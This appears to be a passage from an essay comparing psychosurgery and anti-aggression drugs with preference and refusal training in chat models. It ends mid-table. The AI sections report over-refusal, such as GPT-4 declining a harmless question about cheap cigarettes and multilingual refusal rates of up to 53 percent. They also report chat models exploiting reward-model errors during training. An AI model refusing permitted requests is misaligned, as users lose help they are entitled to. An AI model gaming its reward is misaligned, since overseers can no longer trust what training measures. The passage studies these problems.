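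The psychiatrist Peter Breggin warned of a "return of the lobotomy", and the dispute over psychosurgery, or brain surgery to change behavior or emotions, reached Congress. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), which includes a national commission's report, sets out both sides. Breggin and other critics argued that the damage was irreversible and that surgeons were judging their own results. They pointed out that damage to the limbic system had made some animals more aggressive. They also feared that governments would use the surgery against prisoners, minorities and political dissidents. Three prisoners in California had already undergone it.

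A Michigan court considered amygdalotomy in 1973, in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*. Doctors wanted to test the operation on a man the state was holding as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He and his parents had signed consent forms, but the court ruled that he couldn't validly consent to such a dangerous and uncertain experiment while confined against his will. Experts had testified that the operation would flatten his emotions, make him apathetic and impair his memory, learning and abstract reasoning. Most later test results contradict them on memory and learning. Their prediction about emotion is harder to check because so few surgeons measured emotion.

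Defenders of psychosurgery called it a last resort for people whom nothing else had helped. Ervin argued that a government wanting to control large numbers of people would use drugs, which are cheaper and easier to give in secret. A defender's reply printed with Breggin's essay *Psychosurgery* cites a 1977 study of 20 amygdalotomy patients, whose scores on a set of neuropsychological tests did not change significantly. That set developed partly from tests Halstead had given to lobotomy patients.

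*The Surgical Elimination of Violence?*, by the historian Brian Casey (2015), argues that no finding could have resolved the dispute, because one side cared about the ends that science served and the other about proper standards and procedures. This is convincing about consent and social control, but the surgery's effect on patients' thinking is a factual question, and better tests could have settled much of it.

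### What the National Commission found

Congress had asked the Commission in 1974 to investigate psychosurgery. The Commission hired the psychologist Elliot Valenstein to review the literature, and he found 152 articles with results from psychosurgery patients. More than half contained no objective test results. Of the 70 that contained some, 16 mentioned only an IQ test, which would have missed H.M.'s amnesia.

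The Commission also paid for two independent teams to examine 61 patients. At Boston University, Allan Mirsky, Maressa Orzack and their colleagues compared 27 patients with eight similar people who had not had surgery. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hans-Lukas Teuber, Suzanne Corkin and Thomas Twitchell examined 34 patients whose surgeon had destroyed part of the cingulate gyrus, 18 of them both before and after the operation.

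More than half of the 61 patients improved significantly. In the Boston group, 14 of 27 had very good results. The teams found only two significant mental losses from surgery. The Boston patients had more trouble than the controls switching rules on a card-sorting test, and the other group had difficulty learning a maze by touch, a problem that usually faded. Both tasks call for planning or flexible thinking, which makes these losses more worrying than two random low scores would be. Satisfied patients may also have been more likely to take part, because participants had to mail in a consent form.

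The Commission concluded that some forms of psychosurgery might be valuable and did not recommend a ban. It wanted review boards to approve each operation, with extra protection for prisoners, children and people in mental institutions. One member, Patricia King, agreed that a ban was unjustified but worried that readers would take the report as a stronger endorsement than the members intended.

George Annas, in *Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, objected that the Commission had reached its favorable result only by widening the definition of psychosurgery to include operations for pain. Eleven of the 61 patients had persistent pain, and nine got complete or nearly complete relief. But the Boston patients mostly had depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and about half of them also did very well, so the pain cases can't explain the whole result.

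More importantly, neither team studied amygdalotomy on its own. A few of the Boston patients had damage to the amygdala along with other areas, and the patients' main problems were depression, anxiety, obsessions and pain. The Commission acknowledged in its report that its evidence on four other procedures differed from the Michigan court's evidence on amygdalotomy. The Commission therefore couldn't show that surgeons could remove violence safely.

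This distinction had largely disappeared by the following year. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) cites the Commission as finding that psychosurgery "has positive results and rarely has negative side effects". The department decided not to seek a law regulating psychosurgery, but it planned to ban federally funded operations on prisoners, children, involuntary patients and anyone unable to consent.

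### Stimulation in place of destruction

Surgeons can now treat aggression without destroying the targeted brain tissue. In deep brain stimulation, they leave a thin electrode in the brain and connect it to a small pulse generator under the skin. Doctors can adjust the current, or switch it off if the patient becomes apathetic or confused. They can also compare the same patient with the current on and off, which is impossible with a lesion. Steering offers AI developers a similar advantage over changing a model's weights. However, inserting the electrode can still injure the brain, and switching off the current doesn't repair that injury.

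*Deep Brain Stimulation in Aggression*, by Arfaie, Ruan and colleagues, covers 37 studies with 976 patients. Individual results were available for 160 patients, of whom 144 (90 percent) became less aggressive. Six became worse for a time and one became more aggressive. This rate of improvement looks better than in most of the amygdalotomy series, but the 160 are only 16 percent of the patients, and doctors may be more likely to publish details of their successes.

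Apathy is the most frequent side effect that Arfaie and colleagues list, at 3.2 percent. The true rate could be higher. A patient who has lost interest in everything will have fewer outbursts, which a scale that measures only aggression would record as an improvement. *Amygdala and Hypothalamus* (2019), a historical overview of lesions and stimulation for aggression, calls the clinical results "difficult to interpret".

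### Cognitive side effects of modern psychiatric surgery

The broadest recent comparison covers psychiatric surgery in general, so it can't show what happens to violent patients specifically. *Comparison of neuropsychological side effects between contemporary radiofrequency ablative neurosurgery* (Vilela-Filho, Bannach and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 articles with 2,678 participants. Only 294 participants had surgery for a psychiatric disorder, and in all of them surgeons heated tissue with an electrode. The rest had operations for epilepsy, brain tumors or diseased blood vessels. The review left out deep brain stimulation.

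About 2 percent of the psychiatric patients had a permanent memory impairment, compared with 12 percent of the epilepsy patients. One reason may be that about 63 percent of the epilepsy patients had operations confined to the temporal lobe, where surgery caused H.M.'s memory loss.

Executive function, which includes planning and self-control, showed the opposite pattern. Permanent impairment affected 0.94 percent of the psychiatric patients and 0.37 percent of the epilepsy patients, a statistically significant difference, though each rate represents only about three people. The psychiatric patients did better on this measure than the tumor and blood vessel patients.

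Even three may be an overestimate, because the psychiatric group has exactly the same rate, 0.94 percent, for permanent impairments in language and in perception and movement. Pooling methods can produce a small positive rate even when the studies report no cases, which may explain the repeated figure. If so, the higher rate in the psychiatric group could partly reflect its smaller size, and would be weak evidence that psychiatric surgery harms executive function more than epilepsy surgery does.

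The low rates are not strong evidence of safety either. Vilela-Filho and colleagues counted each patient as impaired or unimpaired depending on whether test scores had changed significantly, so they couldn't measure how severe a loss was or how it affected daily life. A patient like E.V.R., who did well on the tests and then lost his savings and his jobs, would probably have counted as unimpaired. The studies of psychiatric patients also tended to be of lower quality than the others.

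## Drugs for aggression, from sedation to selective action

Doctors can lower the dose of a drug or stop it, much as they can adjust brain stimulation, so a bad result is usually easier to reverse than one from surgery. But a swallowed drug reaches the whole brain, not just the one place a surgeon would target. Many drugs that reduce aggression also make people sleepy or slow, and in one large trial people with Alzheimer's disease declined faster on antipsychotics than on a placebo. In the 1970s a Dutch company began looking for drugs to stop attacks without changing other behavior. It found several that did this in mice and rats, but none became a treatment for aggression. Two drugs now have US approval for agitation in Alzheimer's disease. Both help modestly, and there is little evidence about how they affect thinking.

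### Why a calmer patient may only be a slower one

To hit someone, a person has to be awake, notice them and move quickly. A drug that interferes with any of these will reduce assaults, just as drowsiness after brain surgery can. Doctors have given violent patients sleeping pills and antipsychotics largely because these drugs sedate.

Side effects depend on what a drug binds to. Nerve cells signal with chemicals that attach to proteins called receptors. An agonist is a drug that activates a receptor, and an antagonist is one that blocks it. Few drugs bind to only one kind of receptor. The antipsychotic risperidone, for example, blocks receptors for dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, according to *The Use of Antipsychotic Drugs for Treating Behavioral Symptoms in Alzheimer's Disease*. These chemicals are involved in movement, sleep and attention as well as anger.

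The dose matters because a drug binds more readily to some receptors than to others. In the simplest model,

share of receptors occupied = C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. Suppose K is 1 for a receptor that reduces aggression and 10 for a receptor that causes drowsiness. At a concentration of 1, the drug occupies 50 percent of the first kind and 9 percent of the second. At 10, it occupies 91 and 50 percent. At 100, it occupies 99 and 91 percent, so the last increase adds 8 points of the wanted effect and 41 points of the unwanted one. A doctor who keeps raising the dose because a patient is still violent may end up adding mostly drowsiness.

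Real trials show a rougher version of this pattern. Risperidone reduced aggression in people with dementia more at 2 mg a day than at 1 mg. *Comparative Efficacy, Safety, Tolerability, and Effectiveness of Antipsychotics* describes a ten-week trial of the antipsychotic quetiapine in nursing home residents. Sleepiness affected 2.2 percent of residents on placebo, 8.1 percent on 100 mg and 9.4 percent on 200 mg, so most of the increase had appeared by the lower dose.

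### Antipsychotics and mental decline in Alzheimer's disease

The CATIE-AD trial measured both behavior and thinking in 421 people with Alzheimer's disease who had delusions, hallucinations, agitation or aggression. Researchers at 42 sites randomly assigned them to olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone or a placebo, and gave them a set of cognitive tests at the start and after 12, 24 and 36 weeks. *Cognitive Effects of Atypical Antipsychotic Medications in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* analyzes the 357 patients with enough results to compare.

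On the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, attention and orientation, patients on antipsychotics lost an estimated 2.67 points over 36 weeks, while those on placebo lost 0.21. A combined score from 18 tests fell by 0.51 standard deviations on the drugs and 0.16 on placebo. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004 for each), and the extra loss was about what another year of the disease would cause. The drug group did worse on every measure, though most of the individual differences were small enough to be chance.

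The researchers left out scores from days when a caregiver reported sedation, so obvious sleepiness doesn't explain the result. Milder, unnoticed slowing might explain some of it. On a timed task of joining numbered circles in order, patients on antipsychotics slowed by about 42 seconds and those on placebo by about 5 seconds (p = 0.07).

A more serious weakness of the trial is that doctors could switch patients to another treatment, and the analysis grouped test results by what a patient had been taking for the previous two weeks. *Antipsychotics in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 63 percent had stopped their original treatment by week 12 and 82 percent by week 36. If doctors moved patients who were getting worse from placebo to an antipsychotic, the drugs would look more harmful than they are. However, in a separate randomized trial of 268 people with Alzheimer's disease who had no significant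 behavioral problems, those given olanzapine also declined more than those given a placebo, which makes a real effect of the drug more likely.

The benefits in CATIE-AD were small. Doctors rated the average patient as minimally improved in all four groups, with no significant difference between any drug and placebo. Olanzapine and risperidone had a modest advantage on psychiatric symptoms, according to *Advances in the Diagnosis and Management of Psychotic Symptoms in Neurodegenerative Diseases*. Patients were less likely to stop those two drugs than placebo for lack of benefit, but more likely to stop any of the three drugs because of side effects.

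Earlier trials had mostly found no effect on thinking. Many used only the MMSE, and individual trials were often too small to detect a modest change. When researchers pooled trials with 863 patients on these three drugs and 314 on placebo, the drug groups scored 0.73 points worse. A review of 58 patients' medical records found no decline, but it included only people who had stayed on their drug for six months, so it left out anyone who had become confused and stopped early.

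Results in other patients look better. Early studies suggested that the newer antipsychotics improved thinking in people with schizophrenia. In a later study, 104 patients on olanzapine or risperidone improved about as much as 84 healthy volunteers who had taken the tests more than once, which suggests that the gains came from practice, a problem that also complicated the lobotomy studies. Trials of risperidone in children with disruptive behavior found no drop in attention or verbal memory. Children's scores rise as they grow up and repeat the tests, which could hide a small loss but probably not one as large as in CATIE-AD. The drugs may impair people with dementia more because they have less spare mental capacity.

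### Lithium and anticonvulsants

Some people have sudden violent outbursts without dementia or psychosis. For them, *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* lists lithium, the antidepressant fluoxetine and three types of anticonvulsant (drugs for epilepsy) as the treatments with the most evidence. The same five had the most evidence in a review eight years earlier, and no trial of them published since then had met its quality standard.

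In 1976 the psychiatrist Michael Sheard and his colleagues found that young prisoners with a history of impulsive violence who were given lithium committed fewer violent infractions than those given a placebo. Lithium can also slow people's movements and weaken their memory for words, though these effects are usually mild. A record of infractions can't show whether a prisoner controls his temper better or reacts more slowly.

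Trials of topiramate, another anticonvulsant, have a similar gap. *Topiramate for anger control* found 24 studies of the drug that measured anger or aggression, but only five were randomized controlled trials. In one, women with borderline personality disorder took up to 250 mg a day for eight weeks, and researchers measured their anger with a questionnaire. Topiramate is well known for making some people slow to find words. An anger questionnaire would miss this, and someone with this problem might also argue less.

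### The search for a selective drug

In the mid-1970s the Dutch company Philips-Duphar began looking for a drug that would reduce destructive behavior in psychiatric patients without sedating them. Nobody knew which receptor such a drug should act on, so the company's scientists gave compounds to animals and watched how they fought.

Their first test used male mice that had lived alone, because an isolated male will often attack another male. The scientists looked for the dose of each compound that halved the fighting. The test was quick to run and easy to score, but it couldn't distinguish a selective drug from a sedative. Laboratories were already using the same test to find new antipsychotics.

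For compounds that passed, the scientists borrowed methods from ethology, the study of natural animal behavior. They put a male mouse or rat with an opponent and recorded everything it did. They counted sideways threats, chasing, biting and holding the opponent down as offensive aggression, and sniffing and following the opponent as social behavior. They also measured how much the animal explored and how long it did nothing. The invented figures below show how this works for a ten-minute test.

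| Seconds spent on | No drug | Sedative | Selective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and threatening | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Social contact | 150 | 40 | 160 |
| Exploring | 240 | 60 | 310 |
| Inactivity | 90 | 470 | 100 |

Both drugs cut aggression by 75 percent, so they would have scored equally on the first test. But the test lasts a fixed time, and an animal that fights less must do more of something else. On the sedative it mostly sits still, while on the selective drug it explores. Philips-Duphar counted a drug as selective only if attacks fell while social contact and exploration did not, and called such drugs serenics. A developer who reports only how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests is reporting the equivalent of this table's first row, without showing how the chatbot's other behavior changed.

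The company screened more than 2,000 compounds and chose one, fluprazine, for development in 1980. Eltoprazine followed and had the same profile. In one experiment, rats from an aggressive strain received eltoprazine by mouth every day for four weeks and met an intruder once a week. Their aggression fell and stayed low throughout, which suggests they didn't build up a tolerance. They explored more than before, and the researchers saw no adverse effects. A week after the last dose, the rats were as aggressive as at the start, so the drug had suppressed the behavior without destroying the ability to fight.

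### How eltoprazine works

The company found its serenics by watching animals, and researchers learned only later that the drugs act on serotonin receptors. Eltoprazine is a partial agonist at two of the 14 types of serotonin receptor, 5-HT1A and 5-HT1B, which means it activates them less strongly than serotonin can.

Drugs that activate only 5-HT1A reduce fighting in rodents but often also sedate the animals or slow their movement, while drugs that activate 5-HT1B reduce fighting without those effects. Both receptors occur on the cells that release serotonin, where they limit further release, and on cells that receive the signal. Most of the evidence suggests that serenics work through 5-HT1B receptors on the receiving cells, although 5-HT1A may contribute.

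An experiment on the hypothalamus gives good evidence that eltoprazine doesn't simply make rats sluggish. A weak electric current in one part of the hypothalamus can make a rat attack or move about. Eltoprazine raised the current needed to provoke an attack but not the current needed to make the rat move. A drug that merely slowed the animal should have raised both. Drugs that act on 5-HT1A alone didn't prevent these attacks at all.

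Genetic studies only partly support this. Male mice bred without 5-HT1B receptors are unusually aggressive, as one would expect if the receptor restrains attacks. But restoring the receptor reduced their aggression only when researchers did it soon after birth, not in adulthood. Lacking the receptor seems to change how the young brain develops, so these mice are weak evidence about what eltoprazine does in an adult.

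### A behavior missing from the test

When researchers put male rats with receptive females, eltoprazine reduced the males' sexual behavior, an effect that an encounter between two males couldn't reveal. The reduction grew with the dose, and at the higher doses the males stopped mating. Other drugs that activate 5-HT1B had the same effect.

A plausible anatomical reason is that attack and mating share some circuits in the hypothalamus. In male mice, researchers can make the animal mount by stimulating one group of cells there at a low frequency, or make it attack by stimulating them more strongly. This is a physical example of entanglement, since a drug that quiets those cells could easily suppress both behaviors.

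However, the overlap is only partial. Male mice without the 5-HT1B receptor fight more than normal mice but mate less, so the two behaviors don't always increase or decrease together. Some brain areas are also active during fighting but not during mating. A drug that targeted those areas might reduce aggression without reducing sexual behavior, but nobody has made one.

Eltoprazine was therefore selective only for the behaviors on the scientists' list. The list covered far more than the number of attacks, and the drug's success on it was an achievement. But the list left out mating, and a ten-minute test with an intruder can't show whether an animal has become slower to learn or more forgetful.

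### Why eltoprazine did not become a treatment

Eltoprazine reached phase 2B, in which a company tests doses and looks for signs of benefit in a moderate number of patients. The results were much less convincing than those in animals. In people with intellectual disabilities, the drug did not clearly outperform a placebo overall, although the most aggressive patients seemed to benefit. Philips-Duphar never started the larger phase 3 trials that regulators normally require, and its work on serenics ended in 1994.

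Rodent studies were always an uncertain guide to how these drugs would work in people. Drugs can bind differently to the human and rodent versions of 5-HT1B. The aggression differs too, because a rat that attacks an intruder is behaving normally for its species, while a patient may hit a nurse out of pain, fear or confusion. A drug could completely stop territorial attacks in rats and still do little for aggression with these other causes.

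In the serenic program, researchers sharply reduced one behavior in rodents and kept several others intact, including some that use neighboring circuits. They couldn't establish whether the same is possible in people, because it was doubtful that the drug reduced human aggression. If a patient stays as violent as before, we can't learn from their clear thinking whether reducing aggression impairs other abilities.

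### The drugs now approved for agitation in Alzheimer's disease

In April 2026 a panel of clinicians met to draw up advice on agitation in Alzheimer's disease. Their report, *Targeted Treatment of Agitation in Alzheimer's Dementia* (Tariot, Citrome and colleagues, 2026), gives patients' functioning and safety priority over sedation. The makers of serenics had a similar aim, which requires trials that measure more than agitation.

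In 2023, brexpiprazole, an antipsychotic, became the first drug approved in the US for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia. It partially activates one type of serotonin receptor (5-HT1A) and one type of dopamine receptor, and it blocks another type of serotonin receptor and two types of noradrenaline receptor. In *Brexpiprazole treatment for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia*, Nakamura, Adachi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 410 patients in Japan to 1 mg a day, 2 mg a day or a placebo for ten weeks. They measured agitation with the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, on which caregivers report how often a patient shows each of 29 behaviors. Scores can range from 29 to 203, and these patients began at about 63. Scores fell by 8.0 points on placebo, 11.7 on the lower dose and 15.2 on the higher dose.

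MMSE scores barely changed, falling by an average of 0.7 points on 1 mg and 0.3 on 2 mg and staying level on placebo. A loss as large as the one in CATIE-AD therefore looks unlikely over ten weeks. But the published standard errors imply that the effect of 2 mg could be anywhere from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of about 0.5, a range that includes the 0.73-point loss found by pooling older trials.

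On a scale of daily activities, where higher scores mean greater independence, patients on 2 mg lost 0.8 points while those on placebo gained 0.7. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance alone would not often produce this gap. Nakamura and colleagues judged the changes too small to matter clinically. They may be right, but a drug that made patients slightly less capable would produce the same pattern. About a quarter of patients on 2 mg left the trial because of adverse events, compared with 17 percent on placebo.

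Bakir, Sudo and Gobbo found a smaller benefit in *Brexpiprazole for agitation in Alzheimer's disease*, which pooled three trials with 1,028 patients. The drug lowered scores on the agitation scale by 3.04 points more than placebo, but doctors' ratings of overall severity did not improve significantly.

On April 30, 2026, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved Auvelity, the first drug for this use that is not an antipsychotic. Auvelity combines the cough suppressant dextromethorphan with the antidepressant bupropion, which slows the breakdown of dextromethorphan in the body. Dextromethorphan blocks the NMDA receptor, but The Medical Letter, a bulletin that reviews drugs, says it is unclear how the drug reduces agitation. NMDA receptors are also important for forming memories, which is a specific reason to test whether Auvelity affects memory.

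In the five-week trial behind the approval, agitation scores fell by 14.9 points on Auvelity and 11.6 on placebo. A second trial took patients who had improved on the drug and switched some of them to placebo. Those who stayed on Auvelity went longer before relapsing. Because the second trial left out people who did badly on the drug early on, it gives little idea of how an average new patient will fare.

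Cummings, Grossberg and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Profile of AXS‐05 in Treating Alzheimer's Disease Agitation*, state that Auvelity (AXS-05) was not associated with cognitive impairment or sedation. Two of the four authors work for the drug's manufacturer. The paper gives no cognitive test scores and lists sleepiness as a common side effect, affecting 8.2 percent of patients in the five-week trial.

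According to the FDA label for Auvelity, sleepiness affected 8 percent of patients on the drug and 4 percent on placebo, and confusion affected 3 percent and 1 percent. With about 160 people in each group, the difference in sleepiness is roughly 13 people against 6, which could be chance. Only 1.3 percent of patients in each group quit because of adverse reactions, so any sedation was probably mild for most of them. But reports of side effects are a poor substitute for cognitive tests in people with dementia, because patients may not notice their memory getting worse and their families expect it to.

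Reviewers disagree about whether the drug is worth using. The Medical Letter considers it a moderately effective alternative to antipsychotics. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Dextromethorphan and Bupropion (AUVELITY)*, from September 2026, advises against using it for agitation because it has serious risks and only marginal benefits. No trial has compared the drug directly with brexpiprazole.

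## Preference and refusal training in chat models

Companies shape how chatbots behave largely by having people judge their answers and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. The same method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In 2022 OpenAI found that this training lowered its model's scores on reading and translation tests, then recovered much of the loss by changing the procedure. A year later, its stronger model GPT-4 had about the same average exam score before and after the training, but its confidence in its answers became less reliable. Chat models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, but their underlying knowledge is usually intact.

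### How preference training works

A base model only continues text. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions:

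1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, that gives any answer a score.
3. The chat model answered 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A training algorithm then adjusted the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

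Steps 2 and 3 together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers still use this basic process, though *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that the first step now often uses millions of examples, some of them machine-generated.

The reward model turns rankings into numbers. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

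P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being the contractor's choice, according to the reward model. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. For each pair, the training loss is −log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the contractor chose. The loss is 0.31 if that answer led by one point and 1.31 if it trailed by one point. Training reduces the average loss but can't bring it to zero, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

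A chat model can learn to produce answers that its reward model mistakenly scores too high. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a chat model with one reward model and checked its answers with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores, so part of the apparent improvement was probably not real.

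To limit this problem, developers subtract a penalty when the chat model drifts from its starting point. InstructGPT's training maximized

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( p_new(y|x) / p_start(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log p_new(z)

Here x is a prompt, y is the chat model's answer and r(x, y) is the reward. p_new is the probability of that answer under the model being trained, and p_start is its probability under the model from step 1. The average of the logarithm over many answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. β sets the size of the penalty. At the default of 0.02, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.05 points of reward.

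The researchers added the last term to recover performance lost on benchmarks. It rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text, z, from its pretraining data. Setting γ to zero removes the term.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion weights, when each prompt included a few worked examples. Each test has its own scale from 0 to 100.

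| Test | GPT-3 | After step 1 | After step 3 | Step 3 with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The model lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation when it was trained without the pretraining text. Mixing in that text eliminated the SQuADv2 loss and most of the translation loss, and it raised the HellaSwag score above its original level. Contractors rated the answers about the same with or without the added text, and they preferred the final model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time.

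Strengthening the penalty for drifting worked much less well than adding pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its default in their smallest model, which reduced the reward without fully restoring the benchmark scores. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, and few of OpenAI's customers were asking for the skills these benchmarks test. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills, but using it roughly doubled the training time.

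Part of the loss may also have come from a change in how the model answered. Without worked examples in the prompt, the final model scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5, a gap of 12 points. With examples, the gap was only 2 points. DROP grades an answer by how closely its words match the expected ones. A model that writes "The second largest group was 25 to 44" when the expected answer is "25 to 44" is correct, but earns only about 55 out of 100 on a simple count of shared words. A few examples would show the model that it should answer briefly. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gap came from this change, but treating all 12 points as lost reading ability would be a mistake.

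InstructGPT's capability losses came from preference training in general. Refusing harmful requests can't have caused them, because the training put helpfulness first and the model usually complied with such requests.

### Why Anthropic's larger models improved

Askell, Bai and colleagues had already found that modest steps to make large models helpful, honest and harmless did not compromise their performance (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Bai and colleagues then tried full preference training, including for harmlessness, on seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. The small models' average scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and language fell. The two largest models' average scores rose when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about the same when it did, but both models did worse on a trivia test.

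Programming showed the same pattern, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code. But giving the original code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than training it on preferences. The training may therefore have helped the large model use its existing skills without adding much to them.

Larger networks tend to forget less when trained further, which is one plausible explanation for the effect of size. The effect would also fit Young's prediction that crowding matters less in wider models. However, almost all the human feedback was on answers from models with 52 billion weights, so the small models were mostly learning from judgments of answers quite unlike their own. The format of the multiple-choice questions also helped large models and hurt small ones.

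Size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT was more than three times as large and still lost points. On HellaSwag, which both groups used, its score fell from 79.1 to 75.9 when it was trained without the pretraining text, while Anthropic's large models improved. The difference may come from InstructGPT's first training step, imitating human answers, which Bai and colleagues skipped. InstructGPT's HellaSwag score had already dropped to 74.1 after that step.

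Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment training had "essentially no cost to performance" in large models. Their evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because their benchmarks didn't include SQuADv2, DROP or translation, three of the tests on which InstructGPT's performance fell the most.

### GPT-4's exam scores and its confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the preference-trained model on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the trained model 74.0 percent. Scores in this range had room to fall or rise, so a large general loss is unlikely. Gains on some exams could still have offset losses on others, and multiple-choice questions don't test how well a model writes or carries out a long task.

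An unchanged score would be less informative on many current benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 analysis, which found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer distinguish well among the best models.

GPT-4 did get worse in one respect, its calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it rates as 80 percent likely are correct. On a sample of MMLU questions, the base model was close to well calibrated, and the trained model was significantly worse. Exam averages don't measure this change, but it would hurt a hospital that wanted a doctor to check only the doubtful answers, even if the number of correct answers stayed the same.

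Bai and colleagues note that RLHF usually makes a model's outputs much less varied, which suggests a cause of poor calibration. The training moves probability toward the answers that earn the most reward, and nothing in the reward requires those probabilities to match the chance of being right.

Chat models seem to retain some information about their uncertainty after this training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words when asked was substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. On medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers with an average probability of 96 percent were right 93 percent of the time, so miscalibration may be small in some subjects. Researchers were still looking for remedies in 2026, when *BaseCal* proposed using signals from the base model to correct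 a model's confidence.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked changes in the capabilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, during training. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the answer with the highest reward, then repeated the process. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and fell later, so a developer who tested only common sense and stopped early would have reported a gain.

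Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. All of them reduced the losses, but they also gave up some of the reward. The best compromise was usually the simplest one, which was to average each weight's values from before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

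If training changed a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.50. Setting α to 0 undoes the training, and setting it to 1 keeps all of it. The developer can try many values without retraining the model. Another method, gradient projection, restricts the direction of each step during training.

They also compared averaging with training on old pretraining text, somewhat as OpenAI had done. Training on the old text did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. The text was only about 0.01 percent of the original pretraining data, so it probably missed many of the model's skills.

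Averaging only the early layers of the network improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that help with both kinds of task. This is a counterexample to the idea that shared structure always causes damage. Choosing a separate α for each part of the network improved the trade-off further, including in a second model with 7 billion weights.

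Both models were small, and Bai and colleagues had found the worst losses in small models. The "before" model had already learned to imitate chatbot conversations, so the comparison leaves out any losses from that stage. In InstructGPT, that stage alone lowered translation scores by almost 5 points.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, an early version of GPT-4 declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that it could not help people obtain harmful products. A later version warned about smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free stores.

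Bai and colleagues met the same problem early in their project, when their models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A model can score very well on harmful prompts by saying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Their data collection made this worse. Contractors trying to provoke harmful behavior picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but gave few examples of a good reply. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of ordinary, helpful prompts.

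A model that over-refuses declines too wide a range of requests, but it may still have all the knowledge it needs to answer them. For the user, the refusal is as useless as an answer from a model that lacks that knowledge. To reduce over-refusal, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to grade answers against written rules, then rewarded the model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. OpenAI did not need to reteach the model about the subjects of those safe requests, such as cigarettes.

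More capable models may also learn a targeted behavior with less harm to their other abilities. Bai and colleagues varied the weight given to harmlessness when training reward models. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced the smallest reward model's accuracy at judging helpfulness by 7.4 percent, but the largest's by only 1.5 percent. The researchers suggest that large models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

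### Costs in different languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that over-refusal was still common in open models. They compared four chat models with altered copies that rarely refuse, using harmless prompts that looked suspicious, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The prompts were in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

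Google's Gemma 3 refused 22 percent of the hardest set of prompts in English, 37 percent in Chinese and 53 percent in Vietnamese. Its altered copy refused none. The copy had received no new information, so the original must have been able to give some answer to most of the prompts it refused.

Besides refusals, the two versions also differed in how helpful their answers were. Another AI model compared both answers to each prompt and picked the more helpful one. The table shows how often the copy won, averaged over three sets of prompts. A score of 50 means the two versions did equally well.

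| Model | English | Average of the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
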